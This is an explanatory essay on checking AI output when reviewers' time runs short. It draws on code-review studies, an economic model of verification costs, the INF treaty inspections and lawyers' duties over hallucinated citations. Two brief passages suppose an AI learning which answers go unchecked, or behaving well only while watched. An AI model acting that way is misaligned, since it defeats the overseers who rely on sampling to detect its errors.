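Bui and Mai therefore recommend comparing the final answers after review, with no review as one of the options. Questions on which all the options agree don't need verified answers, because they can't change the ranking. On 700 questions, their method needed about 223 verified answers on average to find an option within one percentage point of the best. On 1,000 new questions, the selected options gave an accuracy of 79.69%, compared with 76.75% when they chose the reviewer by its accuracy alone. The gain was 2.94 percentage points (95% interval 1.51 to 4.37). For two of the four models whose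 answers were under review, the method selected no review.

The gain came from comparing final answers, regardless of which questions the team verified first. Using all 700 verified answers gave almost the same accuracy, 79.98%. Models often disagree on these questions, so the choice of reviewer may matter less elsewhere. The method did not improve accuracy on a separate set of 512 numerical reports, where a small model worked under three different reviewing instructions. Both ways of choosing gave 32.81% accuracy, and even the best option in hindsight reached only 34.18%.

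## More output than people have time to review

The lawyer at the tenants' advice service needs ten minutes to check an answer. If her time costs $60 an hour, a check costs $10, which is worth spending if the average check prevents $30 of losses. But the AI writes 10,000 answers a month, and checking them all would take 1,667 hours. She works about 160 hours a month, enough for about 960 checks.

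Under the rule for a single check, the cost of the lawyer's time is her wage. Once her hours are full, checking one answer means leaving another unchecked, so the cost of a check becomes the loss that the most valuable skipped check would have prevented. If the service hired nine or ten more lawyers, each would prevent losses worth three times their pay. But most of those losses fall on tenants rather than on the service, and a lawyer who knows tenancy law takes years to train.

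### Two costs that move apart

Catalini and colleagues built an economic model around this shortage. For every kind of task, they compare the cost of having an AI do it with the cost of having a person verify the result. In the simplest version,

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience.

Ten times as much computing power cuts the cost of having AI do a task to a tenth but leaves the cost of verifying the result unchanged. Verification cost depends partly on the feedback delay, the time it takes to find out whether the work was good. This ranges from milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches to years for a venture capital investment. A longer delay raises the cost because whoever approves the work is responsible for it in the meantime. A task whose errors show up after a year costs 365 times as much to verify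 as one whose errors show up after a day. A checker with twice the experience halves the cost, unless she also charges twice as much, and Catalini and colleagues warn that experts' pay may rise faster than their speed.

In the model, a firm automates a task when the AI costs less than a worker's wage. It can afford to verify the result when the cost of doing so is within a budget, the most it would pay for safety. These two limits divide work into four zones:

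| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone (perhaps a short program with good tests) | Runaway risk zone (perhaps a 30-year investment plan) |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone (perhaps mending a roof) | Pure tacit zone (perhaps calming a family feud) |

As computing power grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Tasks in the right column enter the runaway risk zone, where a firm can gain by using AI output that nobody has verified, because other people bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues fear an economy in which measured output rises sharply while much of it fails to do what people wanted.

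### Whether checking has to stay expensive

The cost to verify is high in this model mainly because feedback is slow and experience is scarce. But people can often check work without waiting for its results. The manager of the water supply won't know for 30 years whether the reservoir was large enough, but she can read the AI's 60-step argument in three hours. A proof that Lean can check involves no wait. The model from Catalini and colleagues allows for some of this, because better monitoring and audit records shorten the delay and experts can foresee some outcomes.

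Part of the result also follows from how the model defines verification. Once a check becomes automatic, such as a test that a program must pass, it counts as ordinary machine work instead of verification. Verification then includes only the checking that still needs a person, so human time naturally limits it. How much of that checking remains has to be measured, and the theory takes wages, budgets and the growth of computing power as given.

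Fahn and Li observe that reading every line of code made sense when people wrote it at human speed. Successful software teams now put more of that effort into specifications, tests and interfaces, which they prepare before the AI writes the code.

The assumption is therefore too strong for work that a machine can test, but more plausible for advice that depends on judgment or a distant outcome. Even where checks get faster, total review time can grow. If each check takes half as long but there are three times as many outputs, reviewers need 50% more time.

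### More code, thinner review

Software companies offer some of the best evidence on what happens when output outgrows the time for review, because they keep records of who reviewed what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of *pull requests* each engineer completed. These are proposed changes to a program, which colleagues can review before they become part of the code. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3. AI accounts for somewhere between a 1.5-fold increase and the full 2.1-fold increase.

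The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. The shares imply that the number with no human review rose from about 11 to 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, but made up a much smaller share of the total. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

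The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they say they can't rule out other harm to quality. Somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and a security hole or a confusing design may go unnoticed for years. Pull requests to fix bugs also grew faster than pull requests overall, 2.6-fold per developer compared with 1.8-fold. The records don't show whether those bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code. So the study measures how much human review there was, but provides much less evidence about what additional review would have caught.

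In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools raised the number of *commits* (saved sets of changes) by up to 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and the number of releases to users by 30%. The figures for commits and releases are not quite comparable, because the 180% includes work by autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%.

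Demirer and colleagues blame the stages where people still do the work. They fitted a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. With their estimates, unlimited output from one stage would raise the output of the next by at most about 59% if people there put in no extra effort. They call the model highly stylised, and it does not separate reviewing from testing, polishing or deciding what users want, so the 30% does not measure how much reviewing alone limits output. They also did not observe quality directly. Total use of new apps in four app stores did not rise even where many more appeared, which could mean that the extra apps were poor or that users had not found them yet.

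The two studies are compatible if a shortage of reviewers can either delay work or let it through with less scrutiny. The company that He and colleagues studied had some of both, since its AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion.

Review is thinning in open-source projects too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the initial rate for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for other changes, while the median regular contributor's output of code grew by 183%. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, that growth would have cut the rate to about 35%, so the fall is roughly what one would expect from reviewers with a fixed amount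 of time. It may overstate the loss of scrutiny, since AI tools tend to write wordier code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with an AI closed without any explicit review. Those from contributors who didn't own the code were approved faster than those from core members.

### The work of checking, and who does it

Many people who use AI to write code have no reviewers. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 researchers' accounts of a task they had done with AI. To decide whether the code was acceptable, 52.8% said they ran it, while only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. Running an analysis shows whether it crashes, but a wrong formula can still produce a plausible graph. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably related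 to how they had checked, and was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves. Each researcher was recalling a single task, so some may have done more checking than they wrote down.

Even a person with time to check may find the work unpleasant. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), republished by the Kansas Press Association, the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh describes a *verification burden* that consists of mental effort, time and lost motivation. A writer generally knows when a draft is finished, but a checker has trouble knowing when to stop, because she doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. She has to correct any error she finds and then check again, and if she finds none, she has nothing to show for the effort.

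Feigh cites a 2025 randomised trial by Joel Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The trial compared whole tasks done with and without AI, so it can't show how much of the delay came from checking. It also used tools from early 2025. Feigh says such studies don't establish a universal verification "tax".

Checking AI answers is harder where there are few sources to check them against. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, where mobile data can be expensive and AI answers often assume Western conditions. A Nairobi tenant who asks about her lease may get an answer based on English law, then have to pay for data to search for a Kenyan statute that may not be online. About a third of respondents had problems with unreliable or locally irrelevant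 answers. Of these, 91.5% said they verified what the AI told them, compared with 80.8% of the others. The survey did not measure the time or money this took, but it suggests that people who get worse answers from AI are more likely to check them.

People can also pass the work of checking to others. *AI Debt* compares unchecked AI work to a loan that one person takes out and another often repays. Suppose an employee saves 30 minutes by sending an AI-written report to five colleagues without checking it, and each colleague then spends 20 minutes working out whether to believe it. The firm loses 70 minutes overall, even though the employee's timesheet shows a gain of 30.

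### Losing the skill to check

Catalini and colleagues expect experienced checkers to become scarcer as AI takes over the work that trains them. They call this the *missing junior loop*. A junior lawyer learns to spot a bad clause by drafting and correcting hundreds of ordinary ones, and if an AI drafts them all, the firm may have nobody to promote in ten years. In the simple version of the model,

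change in experience = routine work + deliberate practice − *k* × experience,

where *k* is the rate at which experience fades. Experience settles at the level where what people gain equals what they lose, which is (routine work + practice) / *k*. If AI takes over half the routine work and no practice replaces it, experience eventually falls by half. By the earlier formula, checking then costs twice as much at the same wage.

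This equation leaves out what people learn from checking. Programmers learn from reading each other's code, so the model probably exaggerates the loss. But people may learn less from reviewing work than from doing it. Feigh mentions an analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced far better than what they had only read.

Bodkin and colleagues also cite some direct evidence from randomised experiments in 2026 by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster. Reviewing AI-written code requires both reading and debugging. However, the participants were learning something new, so the experiments don't show that experts lose skills they already have.

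Employment figures are more ambiguous. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that employment fell by about 16% among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. Firms may have had other reasons to hire fewer of them, and it will take years to see whether this leaves too few experienced checkers.

The model's remedy is to set aside time for practice that produces nothing for sale, as pilots do in flight simulators. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to test whether people still understand the work. Independent auditors pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Each important aspect needs at least one person who can explain it. If they fail, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until they understand it. An audit takes far less time than reviewing everything, but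 it is still only a proposal, and people can understand a design and still miss a mistake in it.

### How to spend sixty minutes

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, but they leave open how to divide up scarce attention. One method is to rank outputs by the expected loss that a minute of checking would avoid:

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss from the error / minutes needed.

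Suppose the lawyer has an hour left today and four answers to check. For simplicity, assume her checks catch every error and corrections take no time.

| Answer about | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Minutes to check | Expected loss avoided | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deposit claim | 10% | $3,000 | 10 | $300 | $30 |
| Notice to end a lease | 5% | $12,000 | 30 | $600 | $20 |
| An eviction defence | 1% | $40,000 | 40 | $400 | $10 |
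| A noise complaint | 40% | $300 | 30 | $120 | $4 |

At a dollar a minute for her time, all four checks are worth making, but together they take 110 minutes. Following the ranking, she checks the deposit claim and the notice, which takes 40 minutes and avoids $900 in expected losses. If she started with the highest stakes, she would check the eviction defence, not have enough time left for the notice, and finish with the deposit claim, avoiding $700. If she started with the most likely error, she would check the noise complaint and then the deposit claim. That would leave her 20 minutes, too few for the notice, and she would avoid only $420.

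The ranking can fail when checks are long compared with the time available. A check that took the full hour and avoided $1,000 would rank third, at about $17 a minute, but it would avoid more than checking both the deposit claim and the notice. With only a few answers, she can compare the combinations of checks that fit in the hour.

She could spend her remaining 20 minutes checking half of the eviction defence, which might avoid another $200 in expected losses, or checking answers chosen at random. The random checks will usually avoid less today, but her ranking depends on error rates that she has only estimated. If the AI gets 5% of eviction defences wrong instead of 1%, checking one avoids $2,000, or $50 a minute, and should come first. If she keeps following a ranking that puts eviction defences near the bottom, she will seldom check one and may never discover that their error rate is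 higher than she estimated.

Random checks also keep an AI or a careless colleague from learning which answers nobody reads. Bodkin and colleagues likewise combine audits chosen for risk with audits chosen to cover the whole organisation, and report the two separately. The lawyer should also report her random and risk-based checks separately, because answers she picked for being risky will make the AI look worse than it is.

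She should save up the reserve over several days so that the draw can include answers that take longer than 20 minutes to check. Otherwise she will learn only about the ones that are quick to check. The reserve comes to 400 minutes over 20 working days, which is enough for about 15 random checks a month if the four answers in the table are typical. Fifteen checks would probably reveal an error rate of one in five, but it would take many months of checks to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 5%. If eviction defences are her main worry, she can draw more of the sample from those.

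## What "trust but verify" can and cannot mean

The lawyer checks what she can in her hour and relies on the AI for the rest. People in her position are often told to "trust but verify". The slogan became famous through a treaty on nuclear missiles, and missiles are much easier to check than most AI advice.

### From a proverb to a treaty

"Trust but verify" translates a rhyming Russian proverb, *doveryai, no proveryai*. Suzanne Massie, an American writer on Russia, told the radio network PRI (2014) that she taught it to President Ronald Reagan over lunch, just before his 1986 summit with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan then used it constantly, including on 8 December 1987, when he and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. According to the transcript, *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), Gorbachev interrupted to say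 "You repeat that at every meeting," and Reagan replied that he liked it.

The phrase was also useful at home. The Los Angeles Times' *President Is a Proverb-ial Storyteller With Russians* reported that it did much to placate conservatives with deep reservations about the treaty. An opinion piece in the same newspaper, *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, argued that the treaty needed on-site inspections for political reasons, because Reagan and others had spent years telling the public that earlier treaties were unverifiable. A visible check can reassure onlookers whether or not it would catch a cheat.

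### What the inspectors counted

The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives the totals. The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. The American side declared 31 facilities and the Soviet side 133. Over 13 years, American inspectors carried out 851 inspections, and inspectors from the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540. The inspections took five forms:

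| Inspection | What the inspectors did | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Counted missiles, launchers and equipment at declared sites | Once, in the summer of 1988 |
| Elimination | Watched the other side destroy its missiles | For all 2,692 missiles |
| Close-out | Confirmed that a base had shut down | After a base closed |
| Short-notice | Counted what was at a site of their choice | 20 a year at first, later 15, then 10 |
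| Continuous | Checked vehicles leaving one missile plant in each country | Around the clock until 2001 |

In the 60 days of baseline inspections, American teams covered 129 Soviet sites, and the two sides together recorded 7,681 items, according to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. An American team also picked one missile of each Soviet type at random and measured its length, width, height and weight, so that later inspectors could recognize each type.

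For a short-notice inspection, a team of ten named the site only after landing. FAS's *INF Short-Notice Inspections* explains that the hosts then had nine hours to get the team there, and the inspection could last 24 hours. In the early years, 20 visits a year could reach only about one in six of the Soviet sites open to them, but the hosts didn't know in advance which sites would be visited.

Sealed canisters were harder to check. The Soviet Union was converting some SS-20 bases to the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, and American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal a banned SS-20. The SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming through the canister wall. If the reading differed from a benchmark by more than 50%, the hosts had to open the canister. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*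 adds that inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened, whatever the readings were, which let them combine a quick check of every canister with a thorough check of one.

### What made missiles checkable

Inspectors could count and measure missiles without having to judge whether they were well designed or why the other side had built them.

The treaty also made the counting easier. Each side had to list its missiles and the sites where it kept them, update the list every six months, and keep missiles nowhere else except in transit (Reagan Library, 1987). A single missile at an unlisted site would therefore prove a violation, even if nobody knew how many missiles the country had in total. Each side gave the other's inspectors access to the listed sites and promised not to hide anything from the other's satellites.

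Inspectors under the INF Treaty had no right to search unlisted sites, so finding a secret missile there depended on satellites and spies. The inspections ended in May 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) describes how the United States later concluded that Russia had broken the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. Continuing the inspections might not have revealed it, since Russia could have built and tested it at sites that inspectors had no right to enter.

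Some AI advice is as easy to check as a declared missile. If a chatbot drafts a legal brief, a lawyer can count the citations and look up each case. But that doesn't show whether the argument is sound. The brief may omit a decisive case, much as a country might keep a missile at an unlisted site, and she has no equivalent of a satellite to look for it. She also lacks the inspectors' access, because she usually can't examine the model or its full reasoning. The treaty required each side to report changes, but a developer may update a model without telling her.

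### Whether checking leaves room for trust

Suppose parents say they trust their babysitter but watch her all evening through a hidden camera. Most people would say the parents don't trust her. Annette Baier called trust a "fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if the roots were healthy. Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, which people have only if they refrain from checking and challenging.

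One reason for this view is that trust involves vulnerability. People who trust someone accept that he has some freedom to let them down, and monitoring him takes away some of that freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more people monitor someone, the less they trust him, though perhaps only beyond a certain threshold.

The claim that monitoring conflicts with trust has a strong and a moderate version. On the strong version, monitoring someone's performance of a task means not trusting him with that task at that time. On the moderate version, monitoring only tends to erode trust. If the strong version is right, "trust but verify" contradicts itself whenever both verbs apply to the same task at the same time. Reagan could still have trusted Gorbachev to want the treaty while verifying that the Soviet army destroyed its missiles.

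Some philosophers avoid the contradiction by treating trust as the judgment that relying on someone carries little risk. Inspections can then create trust, because they lower the risk. Critics object that this makes trusting a friend no different from relying on an alarm clock.

An argument published in 2022 challenges the moderate version with evidence from couples therapy. Suppose Alice discovers that Sam has been having an affair, and both want to stay together. Alice now has little reason to believe Sam's promises, so a therapist may encourage him to give her access to his phone and keep receipts that show where he has been. This gives her evidence that the affair is over, which helps to rebuild her trust even though she is monitoring him to protect herself from another betrayal. Monitoring can also help someone whose earlier partners cheated or stole to trust a new one. Therapists advise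 couples to reduce the monitoring over time and to set a limit on it, because a couple has not recovered if one partner never stops monitoring the other.

This is a good objection to the claim that monitoring always erodes trust. It is weaker against the strong version, that you can't trust someone while you monitor them, because Alice might have no trust in Sam while she checks his phone and regain it only after she stops. Her case refutes the strong version only if she trusts him a little while she is still checking, which seems plausible, since she stayed. However, the evidence comes from therapists' recommendations and case studies, so it can't show how many couples would have recovered without monitoring.

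Much of this puzzle doesn't matter when the question is whether to rely on an AI adviser. Parents who spy on a babysitter may insult her and lose her, but the tenant who checks a chatbot's answer against clause 14 runs no such risk. Whether she still "trusts" the chatbot while she reads makes no difference to whether she should send the notice. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, similarly finds that the documents that impose duties on lawyers refer to verification and reliance, not trust, because the law regulates conduct rather than attitudes.

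Attitudes still matter in practice, because someone who has stopped questioning an adviser will check it less often and less carefully. Nguyen's description fits the user who should worry most about overreliance.

If the tenant could check every answer perfectly, she would never act on a wrong one, however bad the chatbot was. Its accuracy would affect only how much work it saved her. If she checked nothing, she would depend on its accuracy completely. Real checks are imperfect, so she relies on the chatbot not to make the mistakes that her check would miss. When someone says he verifies what an AI tells him, a useful question is which mistakes his check could catch.

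### Three ways to follow the slogan

"Trust but verify" doesn't specify how much to verify. It could mean checking everything, checking a sample, or checking until the adviser has a good record and then checking less.

**Checking everything** was how the two sides handled the destruction of missiles. Reagan also liked the saying "trust everybody, but cut the cards". Philip Dunne's letter to a newspaper, *Reagan Quote*, traced it to Mr Dooley, a fictional bartender created by Dunne's father. Cutting the cards takes a second, and players do it in every game, so nobody is being accused of cheating. Checking everything makes sense when there is time for it and each check is less of a burden than the loss it prevents. A lawyer who needs three minutes per citation can confirm all 25 in a brief in 75 minutes. Checking everything fails when a check amounts to redoing the work, when checks can't reveal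 the likely errors, or when the AI produces more than people can review.

**Checking a sample** is sound when the overseer needs to know how often the adviser errs and can tolerate some errors. Lawyers do this when they use software to pick out the documents relevant to a lawsuit from a large set. People label a sample by hand to estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found, and courts have accepted this for over a decade. But a sample gives poor protection if a single error is serious, since checking five of the brief's 25 citations would probably miss one fake.

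Williams goes further and argues that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents, because each one is unique and checking one doesn't show whether others are correct. That seems too strong. The tenants' advice service can estimate how often its AI gets lease questions wrong, even though every answer is different, and Williams himself wants researchers to measure error rates for each legal task. He is right that a lawyer can't learn from such a rate whether the brief in front of her is correct.

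**Checking until there is a record** resembles what therapists recommend to Alice and Sam. It is sound if the adviser and the task stay the same and the record is long enough given how much the user could lose. The treaty's inspection quotas also fell over time, but the two sides fixed them in advance, so neither earned fewer inspections through good behaviour. This approach fails when the developer changes the model or the adviser behaves well only while someone is checking. It also fails when the user moves to a new task without noticing. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then has it draft arguments from many long ones.

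A record also covers only the errors that the checks could have found. A lawyer who has checked 1,000 citations and found no fakes has good evidence that the tool seldom invents cases, but almost none about how often it overlooks the case that decides the matter.

These approaches can be combined, as the inspectors did with the canisters. A lawyer might check every citation, examine the reasoning of a few briefs in depth, and do fewer in-depth reviews as the record grows, without stopping them entirely.

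### Lawyers and the duty to verify

Lawyers must settle these questions in practice, because courts can punish them for what an AI writes. A database of court cases involving AI hallucinations now lists more than 2,293 incidents. In July 2024, the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 on lawyers' professional duties when using generative AI. It requires lawyers to reasonably understand a tool's capabilities and limitations, and says that how much they should verify depends on the tool and the task. They may verify less if experience with the tool gives them "a reasonable basis for relying on its results".

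In New York, a court policy in force since June 2026 offers judges a model rule that is stricter about invented material. If a judge adopts the rule, anyone who files a document written with AI must review it carefully and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated cases. Signing the document certifies that the review took place but doesn't show that it was done well.

Opinion 512 allows a lawyer to check a tool's output less once the tool has a track record. The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) calls this wrong because the opinion itself describes AI tools as a rapidly moving target, so last month's experience may not apply to today's version. The article also objects to the Mississippi Bar's advice to "trust but verify", because it tells lawyers to start by trusting a technology whose main risk is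 plausible falsehood. It recommends that lawyers treat every output as unverified until they have confirmed it.

The critics are right about citations, mainly because checking one costs so little. Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and a fake citation would cost her $6,000 in fines and lost business. A three-minute check costs $15, so by the simplest form of the cost rule it is worth making unless fewer than one citation in 400 is fake. Few lawyers could show from their own experience that a tool is that reliable.

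The dispute matters more when checking takes a long time. Opinion 512 gives the example of a lawyer who has an AI summarise a large number of long contracts. If she tests it on some of them and finds the summaries accurate, she may not need to read the rest. If there are 2,000 contracts and each takes 15 minutes to read, reading them all would take 500 hours, while testing the AI on 100 would take 25. By the rule of three, 100 accurate summaries support an error rate below 3%, so about 57 of the other 1,900 summaries could still be wrong. That may be good enough for deciding which contracts to read first, but not if one overlooked clause could ruin a merger. The National Law Review likewise accepts such tests for a first sorting, provided they are recent and use the same tool and the same kind of documents.

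Williams argues that to justify checking less, lawyers would need to know, for each tool and task, how often the tool fails, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Studies of legal AI have mostly measured only how often it fails, and only for particular tools at one point in time. In one study, general-purpose models answered 58% to 82% of questions about case law incorrectly. In another, commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. Both studies tested older models than lawyers use now.

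An invented example shows why the chance of catching an error matters so much:

| Error in a brief | Briefs affected | Loss if missed | Caught on review | Expected loss after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 10% | $6,000 | 99% | $6 |
| Misdescribed ruling | 5% | $10,000 | 60% | $200 |
| Decisive case left out | 3% | $20,000 | 10% | $540 |

Without review, each kind of error would cost $500 or $600 per brief on average. After review, almost all the remaining risk comes from misdescribed rulings and missing cases. A study that counted only invented cases would measure little of that risk.

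Software that checks citations has a similar weakness. In a 2026 test by Patty Liu and colleagues that Williams cites, AI systems reliably caught citations to nonexistent cases, but not citations that misrepresented the contents of real ones. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

Williams is nearly right to argue that reviewing a text can't reveal what is missing, and that the only way to find out is to redo the work. But a lawyer who knows the field may notice that a famous case is absent, and a judge whom Williams cites has complained of AI-written filings that ignore the appeals court whose decisions are binding. A lawyer can also search for the most important cases herself without redoing everything. The New York City Bar Association similarly advises supplementing AI research with human research.

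According to Williams, courts and bar associations have made up for the missing evidence with procedure, such as training courses, checklists and written policies. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case he cites, a law firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output, but one of them still filed documents containing hallucinations. Williams blames the policy for not saying how much verification was enough. But nobody needs an error rate to know that looking up the citations would have been worthwhile when a brief cites cases that don't exist. Better evidence would help more with the contracts, where a lawyer has to decide how many to read.

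She could collect some of it herself, but her figures may be misleading. If a high share of drafts pass the first review, the tool may be reliable or the reviewers may be lenient. Williams therefore wants shared tests for each legal task, kept up to date by researchers, and software that lets lawyers run the same tests on their own documents.

Until such evidence exists, a lawyer who finds verification costly has five options, according to Williams. She can decline the task, do it without AI, use AI only for the parts she can check, verify everything regardless of cost, or verify what she can and accept the remaining risk. A tenant who represents herself in court has fewer choices. She may face the same duties as a lawyer, but she may be unable to judge an argument about case law or to pay someone who can.

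### Never trusting and always verifying

"Never trust, always verify" is a rival slogan from computer security. A network that follows this rule checks a user's credentials at every request, even if she logged in a minute ago. This works because a computer does the check in a fraction of a second. The same rule suits citations, and it keeps people from skipping checks just because the tool has been right so far.

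"Trust but verify" offers no guidance when a check is infeasible. Suppose a town's water manager can't verify an AI's claim that the reservoir will be enough for 30 years. If she rejects the claim for that reason and builds a second reservoir, she is spending the town's money on the claim that one is not enough, which she can't verify either. In the United Nations University's *The “Doubt and Cross-Validate” Protocol*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that people should always question AI, but warns that zero trust without technical literacy "produces paralysis". His example is a farm sensor that is less accurate than a laboratory. It can still transform farming where farmers would otherwise have no measurements, as long as they treat its readings as estimates.

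Nobody can follow the slogan literally, because every check relies on something the checker takes for granted at the time. A lawyer who looks up a case relies on the database. The INF inspectors relied on their neutron detectors and on benchmark readings from an earlier visit.

When the manager can't check the AI's answer, she can still limit what a wrong one would cost. The surveys and permits for a second reservoir come before construction and cost far less than the dam. She could start on those now and compare the town's population and leakage with the AI's forecasts each year. If leakage hasn't fallen by the time the permits arrive, she will know before paying for construction that one of the AI's main assumptions was wrong.
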